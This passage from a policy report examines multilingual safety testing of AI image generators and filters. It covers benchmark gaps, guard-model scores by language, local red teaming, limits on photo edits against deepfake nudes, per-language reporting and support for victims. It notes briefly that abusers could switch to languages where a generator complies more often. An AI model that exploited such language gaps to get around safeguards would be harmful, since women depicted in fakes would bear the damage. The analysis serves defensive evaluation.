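Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. Eighteen of the safety benchmarks do not account for dialect or code-mixing, only five systematically measure how often a system blocks harmless text, and only one covers images.

These figures depend partly on judgment. When the second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors agreed exactly on 51% of the scores. They were within one point on 92%, but on a scale from 0 to 2 that means only that one didn't give a 0 where the other gave a 2. The review shows fairly well what the field neglects, but it is a poor basis for deciding which benchmark is best.

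Translated tests can mislead because translation errors change the questions. One project in the review cut its Bengali error rate from 71% to 12% by having a language model rewrite the translations and people correct them. If most of the Bengali questions contain mistakes, many of a model's answers may be harmless only because the questions were mistranslated.

Translations also tend to be formal. In an Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The benchmark also covers seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia that the usual lists leave out, including regional separatism. Translation alone cannot cover these categories, because there are no English questions about them to translate.

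Averaging scores across languages can also be misleading. On a benchmark built in Singapore, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.9 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. The average, about 41, is far from its score in either language.

One of the review's examples is less convincing. ChatGPT failed 53% of the questions in a benchmark built around Chinese values, but only 1.6% and 3.1% of those in two simpler Chinese tests. Mustafa and Wu suggest that models can do well on translated questions and still fail when local values matter. However, the harder benchmark also used more adversarial questions, which alone could explain much of the difference. Easier test examples can also hide a gap. In one competition, the best hate speech detector scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English, partly because the Bodo examples were easier.

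Good tests would cost a large company relatively little. The professionals who translated and adapted one benchmark's questions across 28 languages earned 19 to 54 dollars an hour. The test of image generators proposed earlier needs about 800 requests per language. If a native speaker wrote ten an hour at those rates, the writing would cost about 1,500 to 4,300 dollars per language. University researchers find it harder to raise such sums. A hate speech collection covering 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

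Paying native speakers to write a test does not guarantee that it is representative. About two thirds of the people who wrote one Arabic benchmark came from Egypt, so it could still contain little of the Arabic spoken in Morocco. Mustafa and Wu also acknowledge that nobody has shown that better benchmarks lead to better protection for users.

### Local testers and paid partners

Fixed questions only reveal failures that somebody has already thought of. Red teamers look for others, as the students in Ghana and India did when they found harms that fit none of the categories on their form.

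Companies seldom publish what red teaming costs. At the highest of the hourly rates above, ten fluent testers working for a 40-hour week would cost $21,600 per language, or about $1.1 million for 50 languages. A company would have to repeat some of this testing for every major new model, although it could turn failures from the first round into automatic tests.

A company with less money has to choose where to start. Mukherjee and Mathew propose ranking language communities by their vulnerability, for example to conflict, and by how much they rely on a service that works badly for them. A small community in a war zone might then come before a large and peaceful one. They don't say how to weigh the two factors, so the method helps a company decide what to consider but doesn't produce a definite ranking. For the highest-ranked communities, they recommend short labelling projects with local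 speakers, which they expect to be cheap.

Many local experts have reason to distrust such offers. Elswah and colleagues found that language specialists in the regions they studied had built moderation datasets and tools, often with students and friends labelling the examples, but few companies seemed to use them. One Quechua linguist said that when their group approached Google about building a text collection, the company proposed that they work as volunteers. Moderators had little power to change policy even when they were the company's only experts in the language.

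Companies' engagement with partners can also be a formality. In an interview for *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026), a Mexican digital rights group described Meta's work with it on gender as "more of a simulation". These accounts come from one side, and a company might reply that it adopted some advice without announcing it. A contract could settle much of the dispute if it set the pay, required the company to answer each recommendation in writing and gave partners the right to add a category of harm to the tests. A stronger contract would let partners delay a launch in their language, though companies would probably resist that.

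More local control does not always protect women better. According to Elswah and colleagues, TikTok adapts some rules to local culture, which can make it harder for users to challenge norms that violate their rights. A single set of global rules does not account for local meanings, but it helps a company resist government pressure. A sensible policy would let local partners extend protection to pictures that a woman herself considers harmful, but not restrict how women choose to appear.

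### Limits on editing photographs

A generator can also block certain changes to photographs of real people, whatever the language of the request, by comparing the upload with the finished picture. The table shows what different limits would stop and what drawbacks they would have, assuming the software works perfectly.

| What the generator blocks | Nude fake | Headscarf removed | Boyfriend added | Harmless uses lost |
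|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity in the finished picture | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Some art and medical pictures |
| Any change to a person's clothes or body | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Trying on outfits, hairstyles or costumes |
| The above, and adding another person | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Putting an absent relative into a family photograph |
| Every edit to a photograph of a real person | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Almost everything, including repairing old photographs |

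As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 10,000 edits to photographs of real people is abusive. A ban on all edits to these photographs would block about 10,000 harmless edits for every abusive one. If 5% of the harmless edits change someone's clothes or body, banning only those changes would block about 500 harmless edits for every abusive one, but it would still allow edits that add a fake boyfriend.

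The case for the narrower ban depends on how one weighs a ruined reputation against 500 people who can't try on a jacket. It looks strong, because people can try on a jacket in other ways. A company could block fewer harmless edits by letting users edit their own faces after a live selfie check. But the company would have to collect biometric data, and the check would not help someone who wants to edit a photo of a friend who has agreed.

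The best practical evidence comes from Grok. Its public account made far fewer revealing images after X began restricting it in January, but nobody knows how many users moved to other tools.

Abusers had many other tools to choose from. Derechos Digitales (2025) describes a study of 105 deepfake apps on Google Play. An activist told Arora and colleagues that ads for one image-editing app promised users they could undress women, while for men they offered changes to suits, ties and shoes. App stores and regulators would have to impose limits on an app like that.

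### Publishing results by language

The EU's reporting rules are a useful precedent for AI companies. They exposed large gaps in staffing between languages, but they have not clearly led companies to hire more people, and accuracy figures for automated tools are still hard to compare.

An equivalent for image generators would need to cover the whole path from a request to a complaint.

| What the company would publish for each language | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
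|---|---|---|
| Number of test requests, and who wrote them | Whether native speakers took part | A large set of translated requests looks thorough |
| Share of abusive requests that produce a picture | The risk to people in photographs | Easy test requests give a low rate |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | Filters that block what they can't read | A filter that understands nothing may also block nothing |
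| Share of requests that failed through misunderstanding | Protection that may vanish with the next model | Graders may confuse a misunderstanding with a refusal |
| Hours worked by red teamers, labellers and investigators | Whether anyone can read a complaint | One multilingual person may appear under several languages |
| Complaints, time to a decision and outcome | How long victims wait | Few complaints may mean that few people found the form |

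The company should also list the countries where each restriction applies, since Grok's rules varied with national law. It should give the date and model version for every figure, because a result for last year's model may not apply to this year's.

Mukherjee and Mathew suggest reporting ratios as well, such as a filter's F1 score in a language divided by its score in English. WildGuard's scores of 17.3 in Arabic and 93.9 in English would give a ratio of 0.18. They propose the same for the success rate of appeals, but warn that a good ratio can hide poor service in English. A company that rejected every valid complaint in both languages would treat them equally, so the underlying rates matter more than the ratios.

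Publishing these results could help abusers by showing them which language to try, for example if a generator complies most often in Quechua. But anyone with a translation tool can already find this out by experiment, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. The company could give exact figures to a regulator immediately and publish them after fixing the worst gaps, with a deadline to prevent indefinite delay.

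Elswah and colleagues recommend a smaller step that would also be easy to apply to AI companies. They want platforms to tell users whether a person or software made a decision, and whether the software was trained in the language of the post. If an AI company rejected a Tamil complaint and had to disclose that nobody who reads Tamil had seen it, the woman who filed it would at least have grounds for an appeal.

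Most of the cost would be in running the tests, which a careful company should do anyway. It would be harder to find a government to require publication. The European Commission could ask for results by language in its guidelines on the nudification ban, as proof that a provider's safeguards are adequate. If it asked only about the EU's official languages, the figures would include Maltese but leave out Tamil and Hausa, as is already the case in the reports on reviewers.

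### Help for victims

None of these measures helps a woman whose picture is already spreading. In Mexico, the activist Olimpia Coral Melo led the campaign for the Ley Olimpia, a set of reforms that reached federal law in 2021. They made creating or sharing intimate sexual content without consent a crime punishable by three to six years in prison. Arora and colleagues report that authorities in Mexico City opened 3,205 investigations of digital sexual violence between 2020 and 2024, and that about 95% never reached the judicial stage. One survivor said prosecutors had lost a USB drive containing her evidence and asked for another copy.

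The movement behind the law then helped build OlimpIA, a WhatsApp chatbot. According to The Star's *AI chatbot helps victims of digital sexual violence in Latin America* (2025), it offers legal advice and emotional support in several dozen languages. It also explains how to stay safe online and refers people to local advocates, legal clinics and support groups. Legal and psychological experts regularly check its answers.

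A similar tool in India could tell the woman in Chennai, in Tamil, which form to use and help her write a complaint in English. It would also work at night, when a helpline might be closed. The local knowledge would be the hardest part to copy. Laws differ between countries, so an answer based on Mexican law could mislead a woman in Bangladesh, and referrals need real organisations to receive them.

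There is little evidence that OlimpIA works. Arora and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including six survivors, two of whom had experienced AI fakes. They don't report how many people have used the chatbot or how many pictures came down as a result. The survivor they quote in its support thanks "Olimpia", who shared her situation and kept her informed, but she seems to mean the activist, not the software. All six survivors lived in or around Mexico City, so the interviews can't show how well the chatbot serves speakers of Indigenous languages. Google funded the fieldwork and employs one of the authors, which matters because the study also discusses how platforms respond to abuse.

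Local organisations can also report pictures for victims through direct contacts at the platforms. Elswah and colleagues found such arrangements in North and East Africa, but advocates complained that companies were slow to answer and sometimes did not answer. Many countries have no organisation with such contacts, and existing contacts can be lost when a company lays off the employee who answered the emails. A formal agreement with a fixed response time would be more reliable. If the organisation could file a valid request on a victim's behalf, the agreement would also make the 48-hour deadlines in US and British law more useful.

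Removing reported pictures faster also makes reporting more useful to people who want to take down pictures that aren't abusive. Users in the Maghreb and East Africa already organise mass reports, sometimes to get abuse taken down and sometimes to silence others. A government with a direct reporting channel could, for instance, have a genuine photograph of a minister removed as a fake.

Arora and colleagues warn that meeting very conservative demands in rules on culturally intimate pictures could lead to "total censorship of women's depictions". If a platform treated every picture of a woman without a headscarf as abuse, a state that requires headscarves could use the rule against women who posted their own photographs.

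Allowing only the woman in the picture, or someone she has authorised, to complain would remove much of this danger. Platforms could also publish the number of requests from each government, give independent organisations direct channels, and let the person who posted the picture appeal. Each protection slows the process, and a woman who fears exposure may find it hard to prove her identity. South Korea's centre shows that a state-run service can remove pictures on a large scale, but such a service depends on victims trusting the state with their pictures.

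Strict filters can also hamper people who offer help. Mexican activists said their posts reached fewer people when they used words related to sex or violence. Arora and colleagues could not examine the platforms' algorithms to confirm this impression. Still, any company that adds a filter should check how it affects posts from support groups.

### Ranking the measures by evidence

The order below reflects how well the evidence supports each measure, which is a different question from how much good it might do.

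| Rank | Measure | Best evidence that it works | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multilingual safety training | Fewer harmful answers in all four models trained | Written answers only, and smaller gains on outside tests |
| 2 | Balanced training data | Gap in wrongful flags nearly closed with 1% dialect prompts | One filter, English dialects and an easy test |
| 3 | Limits on editing photographs | Sharp fall in revealing images from Grok's account | No comparison group, and users may have switched tools |
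| 4 | Native-written tests and local red teaming | Both found failures that standard tests missed | Little evidence that companies then fixed them |
| 5 | Publishing results by language | EU reports exposed gaps in staffing | No clear effect on hiring |
| 6 | Chatbots and local reporting channels | Testimony from victims and advocates | No figures on outcomes |

The first two measures rank highest because researchers could change one thing and measure the result. Editing limits may well prevent more harm than either, since they could work for every language at once and need no training data in any of them. Tests and published results can't stop fakes on their own, but they are needed to know whether the retraining worked in Tamil.

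Speakers of Hausa or Quechua are most likely to get worse service when they file a complaint. Better complaint handling helps them most directly, but it is the measure with the weakest evidence. A helpline could cheaply improve that evidence by recording the language of each complaint, the date it reached the company and the date the picture came down.
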